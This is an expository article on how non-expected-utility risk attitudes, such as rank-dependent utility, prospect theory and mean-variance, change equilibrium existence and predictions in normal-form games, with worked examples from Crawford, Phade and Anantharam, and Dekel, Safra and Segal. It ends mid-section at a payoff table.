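# How non-expected-utility risk attitudes change equilibrium predictions in normal-form games

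## How an opponent's randomization turns actions into lotteries

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its basic model, the normal-form game, consists of a set of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. All players choose at once, and everybody knows the whole payoff table. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may choose their actions at random. He assumed that players rank uncertain prospects by expected utility. Economists and psychologists have been collecting evidence against that assumption since the 1950s, and a smaller literature examines whether an equilibrium still exists without it, which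 strategies form it, and what an observer can infer from it.

Take a game between two players, Row and Column, with payoffs in money. In each cell Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |

No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium in this game. If Row plays Top, Column wants Right; against Right, Row wants Bottom; against Bottom, Column wants Left; and against Left, Row wants Top again. We therefore allow mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions, and write q for the probability that Column plays Left. Bottom still gives Row 5 for certain, but Top now gives 10 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Column's randomization has turned Top into a lottery, a probability distribution over payoffs, and Row needs a way to compare that lottery with a sure 5. An evaluation functional is a rule that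 makes this comparison possible by assigning one number to every lottery.

If both players care only about the average payoff, Top is worth 10q to Row, who is indifferent when q is one half. Column is indifferent when Row plays Top half of the time. These half-and-half mixtures form the game's only Nash equilibrium. They are no longer an equilibrium if Row values an even chance of 0 and 10 at anything other than 5.

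Some comparisons need nothing more than a liking for money. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to pay more than that threshold. Suppose Row had a further action that pays 0 against Left and 9 against Right. With q at one half, Top dominates it, since both pay nothing half of the time and Top otherwise pays 10 instead of 9. Yet against Right alone the new action is far better. Dominance between lotteries therefore depends on the opponent's mixture, unlike the textbook dominance of one action over another, which has to hold whatever the opponent does. It is also purely ordinal: as Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, point out, any increasing relabeling of the payoffs leaves it intact. A functional is monotone if it never gives a dominating lottery the lower value, and gives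 it a strictly higher one when the two lotteries differ. (Some functionals used in finance respect only the weak half of this.)

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Expected utility gives a lottery X the value E[u(X)], the average of the utilities u(x) of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, sets out the four assumptions behind it. Completeness and transitivity let a player rank all lotteries, continuity rules out jumps in that ranking, and together the three guarantee that some continuous function of the probabilities represents it. With the fourth assumption, the independence axiom, this function can be chosen to be linear in the probabilities, which makes it an expectation. Under this axiom, for any lotteries A, B and C and any positive probability p, a player weakly prefers A to B exactly when she weakly prefers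 "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". The chance of getting C is the same on both sides, so C should not matter.

Linearity makes a player with several best replies indifferent among all mixtures of them. Suppose Top and Bottom are both worth k to Row. If Row plays Top with probability p, the mixture is worth pk + (1 − p)k = k. Nash equilibrium relies heavily on this indifference. In the game above, Row has to play Top with probability one half, because otherwise Column strictly prefers one action and stops mixing. Row has no reason of its own to prefer one half, but is willing to play it because every other mixture is worth the same.

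Without the independence axiom, a player may care about the mixing itself. Preferences are quasiconcave if a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than both of them, and quasiconvex if it is never better than both. Strict quasiconcavity amounts to a taste for randomizing, and strict quasiconvexity to an aversion to it. Crawford notes that a player with strictly quasiconvex preferences would pay a fee to avoid tossing a coin between two lotteries she likes equally. This differs from risk aversion, because an expected-utility maximizer can be extremely risk-averse and still not mind the coin toss.

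Cumulative prospect theory can produce both a preference for mixing gambles and an aversion to it. In *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, Phade and Anantharam (2020) describe a decision-maker, Alice, who values a 34 percent chance of $20,000 at 969 and a 17 percent chance of $30,000 at 932, in the units of her functional rather than dollars. If a device gives her the first gamble with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17, she faces a 32 percent chance of $20,000 and a 1 percent chance of $30,000. Because she overweights the 1 percent, she values the mixture at about 1,039, more than either gamble alone. Phade and Anantharam report 1,022.51, which results from entering 0.32 where the formula needs the cumulative probability 0.33, but the ranking is the same. Their other decision-maker, Charlie, has a differently shaped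 functional and values each of two gambles at exactly 2.000, but a half-and-half mixture of them at 1.985.

Experiments on individual choice do not settle whether a taste for randomization or an aversion to it is more common. Crawford reports a study by Coombs and Huang in which 45 percent of the observations were inconsistent with linearity. Of those, 59 percent fitted strict quasiconcavity and 41 percent fitted strict quasiconvexity. Crawford also cites three later experiments that found roughly equal numbers of violations in each direction.

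### The Allais choices

The best-known case against independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais proposed in 1953, with prizes in francs.

| Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 100% | |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | | 90% |

Many people choose A over B, because they do not want to risk ending up with nothing, and D over C, because 10 and 11 percent feel much alike. Under expected utility, no utility function allows both choices. A beats B when u(100) exceeds 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0). Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides gives 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0), and adding 0.89·u(0) to both sides then gives the condition for C to beat D. The two questions differ only in an 89 percent chance that both options share, which pays 100 million in the first question and nothing in the second.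 Under the independence axiom, that shared chance cannot affect the choice.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the pattern among professionals. They offered 156 money managers two choices, built in the same way, between bets on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. The first choice was between a sure $25,000 and a bet with a top prize of $75,000. The second removed the $25,000 that both options paid in one range of the index. In the first choice, 68 percent took the sure sum, and in the second, 77 percent took the riskier bet. The 53 percent who did both violated the independence axiom.

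Researchers now dispute how robust the pattern is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analyzed 81 experiments from 29 studies and call the pattern fragile. It tends to appear when prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when subjects see plain probabilities instead of compound lotteries. It tends to reverse when the experimenter moves equal amounts of probability from the middle prize to the best and the worst. Their data include two experiments by John Conlisk. With hypothetical millions, 44 percent of 236 subjects chose A and D and 7 percent chose B and C. In a pilot with small real payments, the shares were 4 and 6 percent of 49 subjects. A reversed Allais pattern also violates independence, so the reversals don't support the axiom. But they are a reason to be wary of basing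 a theory of games on any one direction of violation. In most of the re-analyzed experiments, especially those with small stakes, at least half of the subjects chose consistently with expected utility.

### Functionals that replace expected utility

When Column mixes evenly, Top becomes a lottery that yields 0 or 10 with equal chance. The table shows how several alternatives to expected utility that recur in the literature on games evaluate this lottery. The functionals have different units, so the last column gives the certainty equivalent, which is the sure payoff that a player finds exactly as good as the lottery. The parameter values are illustrative.

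| Functional | Formula | Setting | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | E[u(X)] | u(x) = √x | 2.50 |
| Rank-dependent utility | sum of u(x)·[w(P(X ≥ x)) − w(P(X > x))] | u(x) = x, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.5) | 4.35 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | gains: sum of v(x)·[w⁺(P(X ≥ x)) − w⁺(P(X > x))]; losses: sum of v(x)·[w⁻(P(X ≤ x)) − w⁻(P(X < x))]; add the two | reference point 0, v(x) = x^0.8, w⁺(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.6) | 3.67 |
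| Mean minus variance | E[X] − γ·Var[X] | γ = 0.1 | 2.50 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | average payoff in the worst share α of cases | α = 0.8 | 3.75 |
| K_a | (1/a)·log E[exp(aX)] | a = −0.1 | 3.80 |

*Rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, replaces probabilities with decision weights. The weight on a payoff x is w(probability of getting at least x) minus w(probability of getting more than x), where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. In the example, 10 gets the weight w(0.5), about 0.435, and 0 gets the rest. The same w produces the Allais choices, because raising a probability from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.095 to the decision weight, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.007. With prizes in millions and u(x) = x^0.2, option A is worth 2.51 and B 2.48, while C is worth 0.57 and D 0.76. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*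 (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) applies w from the worst payoff upward instead, so the function that gives the lottery a value of 4.35 here would give it 5.65 there.

*Cumulative prospect theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) uses separate weighting functions for gains and losses relative to a reference point. A value function v, equal to zero at the reference point, replaces u. With the reference point at 0, the lottery contains no losses, and the formula coincides with rank-dependent utility. If the reference point is instead 5, losses count double, and gains and losses share the same weighting function, then winning is a gain of 5 and losing is a loss of 5, each with a weight of about 0.448, and the certainty equivalent becomes 4.23. The two weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows for lotteries that mix gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman's original 1979 theory transformed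 each probability on its own and could rank a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. Using cumulative probabilities prevents this.

*Mean minus variance* is simple and popular in finance, but it is not monotone. With a weight of γ = 0.1 on variance, an even chance of 0 and 30 has mean 15 and variance 225, so its value is −7.5. The player therefore prefers a certain 0 to a lottery that never pays less than 0. The functional also implies an aversion to mixing. The variance of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their variances plus a term that grows with the distance between their means, so the mixture is never better than the better of the two.

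*Conditional value-at-risk* averages the worst share α of cases and ignores the rest. With α = 0.8, that share consists of the 50 percent chance of 0 and 30 of the 50 percentage points of winning 10, so the lottery is worth 3.75. With α at or below 0.5, the lottery is worth 0 even if the top prize is raised, so the functional respects dominance only weakly. It too is quasiconvex.

*K_a* is the certainty equivalent of a player with constant absolute risk aversion, which means that adding a fixed sum to every payoff does not change the player's attitude to a gamble. The player is risk-averse when a is negative and risk-seeking when a is positive (K_a = 6.20 at a = 0.1), and K_a approaches the mean as a approaches zero. The entropic risk measure from finance, in the form that Liang and colleagues use, is K_a with a = −β.

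All six certainty equivalents in the table lie below 5, so each of these Row players strictly prefers Bottom when Column mixes evenly, and the half-and-half equilibrium no longer exists. But the players prefer Bottom for two different reasons.

Two of the functionals, √x utility and K_a, only rescale payoffs nonlinearly. K_a is not linear in probabilities because of its logarithm, but with negative a it ranks lotteries the same way as the expectation of −exp(aX), which is linear, so the player satisfies independence. For √x utility, an analyst can replace Row's payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 with 3.16, 2.24 and 0 and then apply ordinary game theory, including Nash's existence theorem. This curvature of utility is the only source of risk aversion under expected utility.

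The other four are nonlinear in the probabilities, at least at the settings in the table, so relabeling payoffs cannot reproduce them, just as no utility function could produce the Allais choices. In rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, risk attitudes depend on both the curvature of u and probability weighting, so a player with linear u can still be cautious. Mean minus variance is nonlinear because the variance includes the square of the mean, which contains products of probabilities. An average of several K_a with different values of a also violates independence, although each K_a satisfies it. These averages appear later as monotone additive statistics.

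### Which lottery the player evaluates

When the functional is nonlinear, we have to specify what it applies to. Let Row be the rank-dependent player from the table, and let Column play Left with probability 0.6185. Top and Bottom are then each worth 5 to Row. Suppose Row chooses between them by tossing a fair coin.

Under whole-lottery evaluation, Row applies the functional to the distribution that both players' randomization produces together: 10 with probability 0.309, 5 with probability 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This distribution is worth about 4.85, while each action alone is worth 5, so Row prefers either action to the coin. When players refuse to mix in this way, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. Under action-by-action evaluation, Row applies the functional to Top's and Bottom's lotteries separately. Both are worth 5 and the coin adds no risk, so Row is indifferent among all mixtures.

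Under expected utility the two procedures agree, which is why textbooks seldom mention the choice. Under other preferences, authors differ on which to use. Crawford's preference functions evaluate the whole distribution, as does the criterion in later work by Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou. Liang and colleagues evaluate each action separately because a player's mixture in their learning model only records past action frequencies. Sandomirskiy and colleagues also attach a lottery to each action. Phade and Anantharam treat both procedures, tying them to two old readings of a mixed strategy, as deliberate randomization or as the other players' uncertainty about a definite choice.

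### Equilibria that do not depend on risk attitudes

Risk attitudes do not affect pure equilibria, because a player who expects definite actions from the others gets a sure payoff from each of their own actions. If Row's payoffs stay as in the game above, but Column gets 10 for Left against Top, 0 for Left against Bottom, and 5 for Right in either case, then Top with Left and Bottom with Right are both equilibria. A Row who expects Left for certain compares a sure 10 with a sure 5 and prefers the 10, however cautious Row is. Row cannot gain by randomizing either, since a sure 10 dominates every mixture of 10 and 5. By the same argument, in any finite game with deterministic payoffs and monotone functionals, the set of pure equilibria is the same for every risk attitude and under both ways of evaluating.

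Phade and Anantharam state this for prospect theory, where neither the reference point nor the value and weighting functions affect the pure equilibria. A game without a pure equilibrium, such as the one this section began with, therefore still has none when its players' risk attitudes change. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Leclerc, extends the point to players whose reference point is the outcome they expect in equilibrium. The pure equilibria again match the classical ones, and only the mixed equilibria differ.

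Both conditions are needed. If the cell Top–Left paid Row 0 or 20 with equal probability instead of a sure 10, Row would face a lottery even when both players chose definite actions. That lottery has mean 10 and variance 100, so a mean-minus-variance Row with γ = 0.1 would value it at 0 and switch to Bottom. To see why monotonicity is needed, return to the sure 10 and suppose that Row values a lottery at its mean plus its variance, and evaluates the whole lottery. Against a certain Left, tossing a coin between the sure 10 and the sure 5 has mean 7.5 and variance 6.25. This Row values the coin toss at 13.75, more than the sure 10 from Top, and so abandons an equilibrium that every monotone player would keep.

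## A two-by-two game with no Nash equilibrium

A game with no pure equilibrium can have an equilibrium only if its players are willing to mix. Crawford constructed a game in which they are not. Column pays Row the amount in the table, where r is a positive sum of money.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | r |

Suppose both players prefer dominating lotteries and use whole-lottery evaluation, and at least one of them, say Row, has strictly quasiconvex preferences and so dislikes mixing. Crawford showed that the game then has no Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, whenever r differs from 1.

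No pair of definite actions is stable, because Row wants to play Up against Left and Down against Right, and Column wants to avoid exactly those two cells. A pair in which only one player mixes isn't stable either. Against a definite action, one of the mixer's actions yields more money for certain, so the mixer should always play it. The remaining possibility is that both players mix. If Column plays Left with probability q, Up pays 1 with probability q, and Down pays r with probability 1 − q. The prizes differ, so these are different lotteries for every q between 0 and 1. Row likes a mixture of them less than the one it prefers, or less than either if it likes them equally, so Row won't mix. This argument doesn't depend on Column's attitude to mixing, so Column can be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

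The exception is r = 1. If q is one half, Up and Down both give Row an even chance of winning 1. Tossing a coin between them leaves the distribution of money unchanged, so Row has no reason to dislike mixing. The same is true for Column when Row plays Up half of the time. Half-and-half is therefore a Nash equilibrium for any players who care only about the distribution of money, however averse they are to mixing. At r = 1.01 this equilibrium no longer exists. Crawford finds the contrast somewhat startling, but it is consistent with the rule that a limit of equilibria must be an equilibrium, since that rule doesn't require every equilibrium to be a limit of others. In a zero-sum game where both players mix uniformly, neither can alter the distribution of money if and only if each payoff appears equally often in every row of the table and equally often in every column. Crawford takes this condition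 from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and infers that mixed equilibria between players with a strict aversion to mixing are extremely rare.

### What quasiconcavity repairs

Nash's first existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof assigns to each pair of strategies the set of the players' best replies to it, so an equilibrium is a pair that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if there is always a best reply, any limit of best replies is a best reply to the limiting strategy, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Continuous preferences ensure the first two conditions, and expected utility ensures the third because it is linear in probabilities.

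Quasiconcave preferences are enough to satisfy the third condition, even if they aren't linear. Under such preferences, any mixture of two best replies is at least as good as the worse of them, and since both are best, the mixture is too. Crawford points out that von Neumann's original theorem for two-person zero-sum games assumed only quasiconcavity. The condition fails under strictly quasiconvex preferences, because at the q where Row switches from Down to Up, both actions are best replies but no mixture of them is.

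The repair assumes that players can commit to the result of their own randomization. A player may prefer a mixture to either action and still want to switch once the coin has landed on the action she likes less. If she can switch then, she will, so the mixture was never really available to her. Phade and Anantharam therefore imagine a trusted party or a device that draws the action and carries it out without consulting her again.

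### A worked case

Let r be 2. Row values a lottery at its mean minus γ times its variance, with γ = 1, and Column cares only about the average payment. Up has mean q and variance q(1 − q), so it is worth q². Down has mean 2(1 − q) and variance 4q(1 − q), so it is worth (1 − q)(2 − 4q). The two values are equal when 3q² − 6q + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 1 − 1/√3, about 0.423. Row plays Down when q is below this value and Up when q is above it.

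At q = 0.423, each of Row's actions is worth about 0.179, but their mean payoffs are 0.423 and 1.155. If Row plays Up with probability p, the difference in means adds variance, which lowers the value of the mixture below 0.179 by p(1 − p) times the squared difference, or 0.536p(1 − p). An even mixture is worth only about 0.045.

If Row plays Up with probability p, Column expects to pay p after Left and 2(1 − p) after Right, so Column will mix only if p = 2/3. That mixture is worth about 0.060 to Row, a third of what either action gives alone, so Row won't play it. Column then strictly prefers one action and stops mixing. This leaves only the pairs of pure actions, none of which is an equilibrium.

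Mean minus variance does not quite satisfy Crawford's assumptions, because it penalizes a mixture only when the two lotteries have different means, and at q = 2/3 the means are equal. This does not create an equilibrium, since at that q Row values Up at 4/9 and Down at −2/9 and so plays Up.

The value of −2/9, for an action that never pays less than 0, is another case where this functional violates dominance. The game still has no equilibrium if Row's functional respects dominance. Suppose Row has a rank-dependent functional with linear utility and w(p) = p², which respects dominance and is strictly quasiconvex. Up is then worth q² and Down 2(1 − q)². Row is indifferent at q = 0.586, where each action is worth 0.343, but the mixture that Column needs is worth only 0.298. Crawford's argument applies to every monotone, strictly quasiconvex functional.

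### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford responded by keeping the preferences and changing the definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the same mixture describes both what Row does and what Column expects Row to do, so Row must be as uncertain about Row's own action as Column is. Crawford regards this requirement as arbitrary, though harmless under expected utility.

An equilibrium in beliefs consists of two probability distributions, P for Column's belief about Row's action and Q for Row's belief about Column's. P must be a distribution over Row's best replies to Q, and Q a distribution over Column's best replies to P. These best replies may be mixtures if a player likes mixing. Both beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

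In the worked case, Q puts probability 0.423 on Left, which makes Up and Down Row's two best replies. P puts 2/3 on Up and 1/3 on Down, which makes Left and Right equally good for Column. Each belief therefore assigns probability only to best replies. No other pair of beliefs does this. At any other Q, Row has a single best reply, which Column must expect with certainty. Column then also has a single best reply, so the result would be a pure equilibrium, which we have already ruled out. If both players were risk-neutral, P would be the same but Q would put 2/3 on Left, so Row's aversion to variance changes only the belief about Column.

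To prove that such beliefs exist in general, Crawford uses a convexified version of the game. For each level of value, he takes all of a player's strategies that reach that level and adds every mixture of them, which makes the player's preferences quasiconcave. In the worked case, Row's only strategies worth at least 0.179 at q = 0.423 are Up and Down. Adding their mixtures gives all of Row's strategies, so the convexified Row is indifferent among them and is willing to play Up with probability 2/3. More generally, Crawford's first theorem shows that a pair of beliefs is an equilibrium in beliefs exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the convexified game. Players in the convexified game have continuous, quasiconcave preferences, so a standard result guarantees that it has a Nash equilibrium. Every finite game whose players have continuous preferences therefore has an equilibrium in beliefs,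 whether or not they like to mix. Crawford calls this result significant but "mathematically trivial". If preferences are already quasiconcave, convexifying changes nothing and equilibrium in beliefs coincides with Nash equilibrium.

The drawback is that the theory no longer predicts what a player does. Row will play either Up or Down for certain, but the theory doesn't determine which. The 2/3 is only Column's belief about Row's choice. Crawford accepts this, noting that a player's choice among best replies doesn't affect that player's welfare. He quotes Robert Aumann's description of matching pennies, in which each player knows very well what he will do and only his opponent assigns it probability one half. On this reading, the common complaint that businessmen don't randomize is not an objection, because the theory doesn't require players to randomize.

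It is less clear why Column should believe that Row plays Up with probability 2/3. An indifferent expected-utility player also has no reason to choose the equilibrium mixture, but could choose it without losing anything, which would make Column's belief correct. In the worked case, Row would lose two thirds of the value by doing so. The belief has to come from something outside the game, such as a large population of Row players of whom two thirds happen to play Up.

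### How the prediction moves when payoffs change

Under expected utility, raising one of Row's payoffs in a game with a mixed equilibrium changes Column's equilibrium mixture but not Row's, because Column's mixture has to keep Row indifferent. Crawford asked whether this holds without the independence axiom, at equilibria in which every action has positive probability.

When both players have strictly quasiconvex preferences, the belief about Row still has to make Column indifferent between pure actions, so it depends only on Column's payoffs. Suppose that in the worked case Row's prize for Down against Right rises from 2 to 3, while Column's payment stays at 2. Column still expects Up with probability 2/3. The probability of Left rises from 0.667 to 0.75 for a risk-neutral Row and from 0.586 to 0.634 for the Row with w(p) = p². For the mean-minus-variance Row it falls from 0.423 to 0.317,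 because the larger prize adds more variance than mean and so makes Down less attractive. This reversal occurs because mean-minus-variance preferences violate dominance.

A smooth nonlinear functional has a linear approximation at every lottery, just as a curve has a tangent at every point, and each approximation is an expected-utility functional. Crawford also tested the broader conjecture that any qualitative result that holds for all expected-utility players of some class also holds for nonlinear players whose approximations all belong to that class. The conjecture is nearly right for strictly quasiconvex players. The formula for the change in beliefs has the same form as under expected utility, but it combines approximations taken at different lotteries, because such a player's best replies lie far apart. The conjecture is correct if preferences satisfy betweenness, which means that a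 mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them.

When players have a taste for mixing, meaning strictly quasiconcave preferences, a change in Row's payoff generally shifts Row's own mixture as well as Column's. A higher payoff from Up does not necessarily strengthen Row's incentive to move probability toward Up, even if Row respects dominance. An economist who assumes expected utility can therefore predict the wrong direction for these effects.

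### Three concepts in one game

Players with the usual inverse-S probability weighting are neither consistently averse to mixing nor fond of it. Phade and Anantharam give an example with the following payoffs, with Row's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column is risk-neutral and mixes only if Row plays Top with probability one half. Row has linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.5). Row's best reply is Top for certain until the probability of Right reaches about 0.34, where it jumps to a mixture with 99.6 percent on Bottom. Row prefers this mixture to Bottom alone because the remaining 0.4 percent adds a very small chance of winning 4, and Row overweights such chances. The jump skips the probability of one half that Column needs in order to mix, so no Nash equilibrium exists.

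Phade and Anantharam prove that every finite game between players with cumulative prospect theory preferences has an equilibrium if players' beliefs can be probability distributions over their opponents' best replies, including mixed ones. This equilibrium concept is in effect Crawford's. In the example, Row believes that Column plays Right with probability 0.34. Column believes that Row is about equally likely to play Top for certain or to use the 99.6 percent mixture, so Column considers Top and Bottom equally probable overall.

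Another solution concept defines beliefs over pure actions only. Row must then be indifferent between Top and Bottom, which requires Right to have probability 0.38. At that probability Row would prefer a slight mixture to either action, but mixtures are not available. The concept amounts to evaluating each action separately, and an equilibrium always exists under it for prospect-theory players. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) separate a player's own randomization from the opponent's differently, by allowing players to care about the order in which two-stage lotteries resolve. Existence then depends on whether players see themselves as moving first or second.

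So the same game has no Nash equilibrium, an equilibrium in beliefs at 0.34, and an equilibrium in beliefs about definite actions at 0.38. If preferences are quasiconcave, any mixture of best replies is also a best reply, and Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs coincides with Nash equilibrium. If they are strictly quasiconvex, mixing two different lotteries is never a best reply, and Crawford's concept coincides with equilibrium in beliefs about definite actions. Under expected utility, all three concepts coincide.

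The choice of concept also affects how one computes an equilibrium. The textbook method for a two-by-two game is to solve for the probabilities that make each player indifferent between actions. This method always works with beliefs about definite actions, because every action with positive probability must be a best reply. It can fail with the other two concepts. In this example, Row values Top at 2.10 and Bottom at 2.05 when the probability is 0.34, yet Bottom has probability one half.

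Whether prospect-theory players lose their Nash equilibrium depends on the payoffs. Rindone, Greco and Di Gaetano (2013), in *On prospects and games*, derived a condition for two-by-two games in which one of Row's actions has both the best and the worst payoff. The condition uses the ratio of what this riskier action gains over the safer one in the good case to what it loses in the bad case. For a simplified weighting function, Row's best reply changes continuously with Column's mixture if this ratio is at least (1 − α)/α, where α is the probability at which the player's weighting function switches from overweighting to underweighting. The threshold is 2 when α is one third. Below the threshold, the best reply jumps from one action to the other. An equilibrium exists if the condition holds for both players, but in a game without a pure equilibrium, a jump in either player's best reply removes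 it. With payoffs of 6 and 1 for the riskier action and 3 and 2 for the safer one, the ratio is 3 and Row is willing to mix. In Phade and Anantharam's game the ratio is 1, so one would expect a jump, although they use a different weighting function.

### Predicting a set of strategies

Klaus Ritzberger showed in *A Note on Games under Expected Utility with Rank Dependent Probabilities* (1994), and again in a 1996 article on the same subject, that rank-dependent players may have no Nash equilibrium, but that solution concepts which predict a set of strategies still work. Such sets also survive small departures from expected utility. Ritzberger saw conceptual shortcomings in some of these concepts, so the papers propose a new one, fixed sets under the best-reply correspondence.

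In *Games under Strategic Uncertainty*, a thesis that Ritzberger supervised, Jungbauer (2011) defines a fixed set by two requirements. Every strategy combination in the set must be a best reply to some combination in the set, and every best reply to a combination in the set must also be in it. Nash equilibrium imposes only the first requirement, on a set with one member. Jungbauer adds the second because players who have not fully worked out what the others will do cannot dismiss an action that would be a best reply to something they consider possible.

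One of Jungbauer's examples has these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

Row again has linear utility and squares probabilities, and Column is risk-neutral. Row is indifferent when Left has probability 1/4, and each action is then worth 1.125. Column will mix only if Row mixes evenly, but an even mixture is worth only 1.031 to Row, so there is no Nash equilibrium. The four cells together form a fixed set. Best replies cycle from Top–Left to Bottom–Left, Bottom–Right, Top–Right and back to Top–Left, with the players taking turns to move. The four cells in Crawford's game also form a fixed set.

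The fixed set is a weak prediction because it excludes no action and assigns no probabilities to the cells. An equilibrium in beliefs is far more specific, but a fixed set exists under weaker conditions. In a variant of the example, Row adds a small fixed bonus to the weight of any event that has positive probability. If the probability of Left is strictly between 0 and 1/4, Row then has no best reply, because Row wants some chance of winning 3 but wants to play Bottom as rarely as possible to get it, and there is no smallest positive probability. Row is never indifferent between two best replies, so Column's belief of one half cannot be spread across several best replies, and even an equilibrium in beliefs doesn't exist. Crawford's theorem does not apply because these preferences are discontinuous. The four cells are still a fixed set. More generally, a fixed set of pure strategies exists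 in every finite game whose players can rank the definite outcomes completely and transitively, regardless of their preferences over lotteries.

### When aversion to mixing does no harm

Quasiconvexity helps establish that a pure equilibrium exists, because a player with quasiconvex preferences always has a definite action among the best replies and so never needs to randomize. In *Pure-Strategy Equilibria with Non-Expected Utility Players*, Chen and Neilson (1999) extended a theorem guaranteeing a pure equilibrium to cover players who violate independence, and found that quasiconvexity in the probabilities can replace linearity. According to Rindone and colleagues, the result also requires continuity and a preference for dominating lotteries. Such a theorem cannot provide an equilibrium in Crawford's game, because the game's payoffs rule out a pure equilibrium for any two players who prefer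 more money to less.

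## Whether a player's own randomization counts as risk

Crawford's game has no Nash equilibrium because Row, who dislikes mixing, counts Row's own randomization as part of the risk. When both players mix, each makes a random draw, and Crawford's players multiply the probabilities of the two draws, which is an assumption about their preferences. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, dropped this assumption for two-player games. They found that an equilibrium always exists if players picture their own draw as coming first, but may not exist if they picture it as coming second.

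### Reduction and compound independence

A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. A player who satisfies the *reduction* axiom cares only about the final probabilities of the payoffs, and so treats a compound lottery as the simple lottery obtained by multiplying the probabilities across the two stages. Under *compound independence*, replacing one of the second-stage lotteries with one the player prefers improves the compound lottery, whatever the other prizes are. A player who satisfies this axiom can replace each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and then evaluate the resulting simple lottery.

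For the rank-dependent Row from the first section, Top (10 against Left, 0 against Right) and Bottom (always 5) are each worth 5 when Column plays Left with probability 0.6185. A fair coin toss between them is worth 4.85 under reduction, but under compound independence its value depends on the order of the draws. If Row's coin comes first, it selects one of two lotteries, each with a certainty equivalent of 5, so the toss is worth 5. If Column's draw comes first, Left gives Row an even chance of 10 or 5, worth 7.17, and Right gives an even chance of 5 or 0, worth 2.17. The toss is then worth 4.67, the value of a 61.85 percent chance of 7.17 and otherwise 2.17.

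A player who satisfies both reduction and compound independence also satisfies the ordinary independence axiom. If X is better than Y, compound independence makes a toss between X and Z better than a toss between Y and Z, and reduction turns these tosses into the single-stage mixtures that ordinary independence compares. Segal's *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990) showed that the two axioms and continuity together imply expected utility, while each axiom alone is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. A theory that keeps continuity but not expected utility must therefore give up at least one of the two axioms. Crawford kept reduction. Segal judged that people sometimes violate reduction but seem to satisfy compound independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suspected that reduction was the critical assumption in their theory, and hoped someone would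 find a way to relax it so that players could like or dislike gambling as such.

### When the player's own draw comes first

Neither player sees the other's draw before acting, so the order of the draws exists only in a player's mind. On the first view, Row's coin selects an action, and Row then faces the lottery that Column's mixture attaches to that action. Dekel and colleagues proved that every game has a Nash equilibrium if both players see the game this way and their preferences are continuous, respect dominance, and satisfy compound independence.

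To see why, fix Column's mixture. Each of Row's actions then yields a lottery with some certainty equivalent. Let c be the highest of these. By compound independence, Row values a mixture of actions as if it were a simple lottery over their certainty equivalents. If the mixture uses only actions worth c, this lottery pays c for sure, so the mixture is as good as the best single action. If it also uses an action worth less than c, a sure c dominates it, so the mixture isn't a best reply. Row's best replies are therefore exactly the mixtures of the best actions, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's theorem needs this property, which fails in Crawford's game when players are averse to mixing. The theorem's other conditions follow from continuity.

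The proof doesn't use reduction, and it allows Row to violate ordinary independence in any way. It also gives action-by-action evaluation an axiomatic basis. A player who satisfies compound independence and takes the first view evaluates each action's lottery separately, and her own randomization adds no risk.

The same argument works with three or more players, though each player must also decide how to combine her opponents' draws. She can multiply their probabilities or picture the draws happening in some order. Different choices may lead to different equilibria, but at least one exists in each case.

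### When the player's own draw comes second

On the second view, Column's action is already fixed when Row's coin lands, but Row doesn't know what it is. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which this timing removes the equilibrium. The following payoffs, with Row's first, produce the best replies in their example.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

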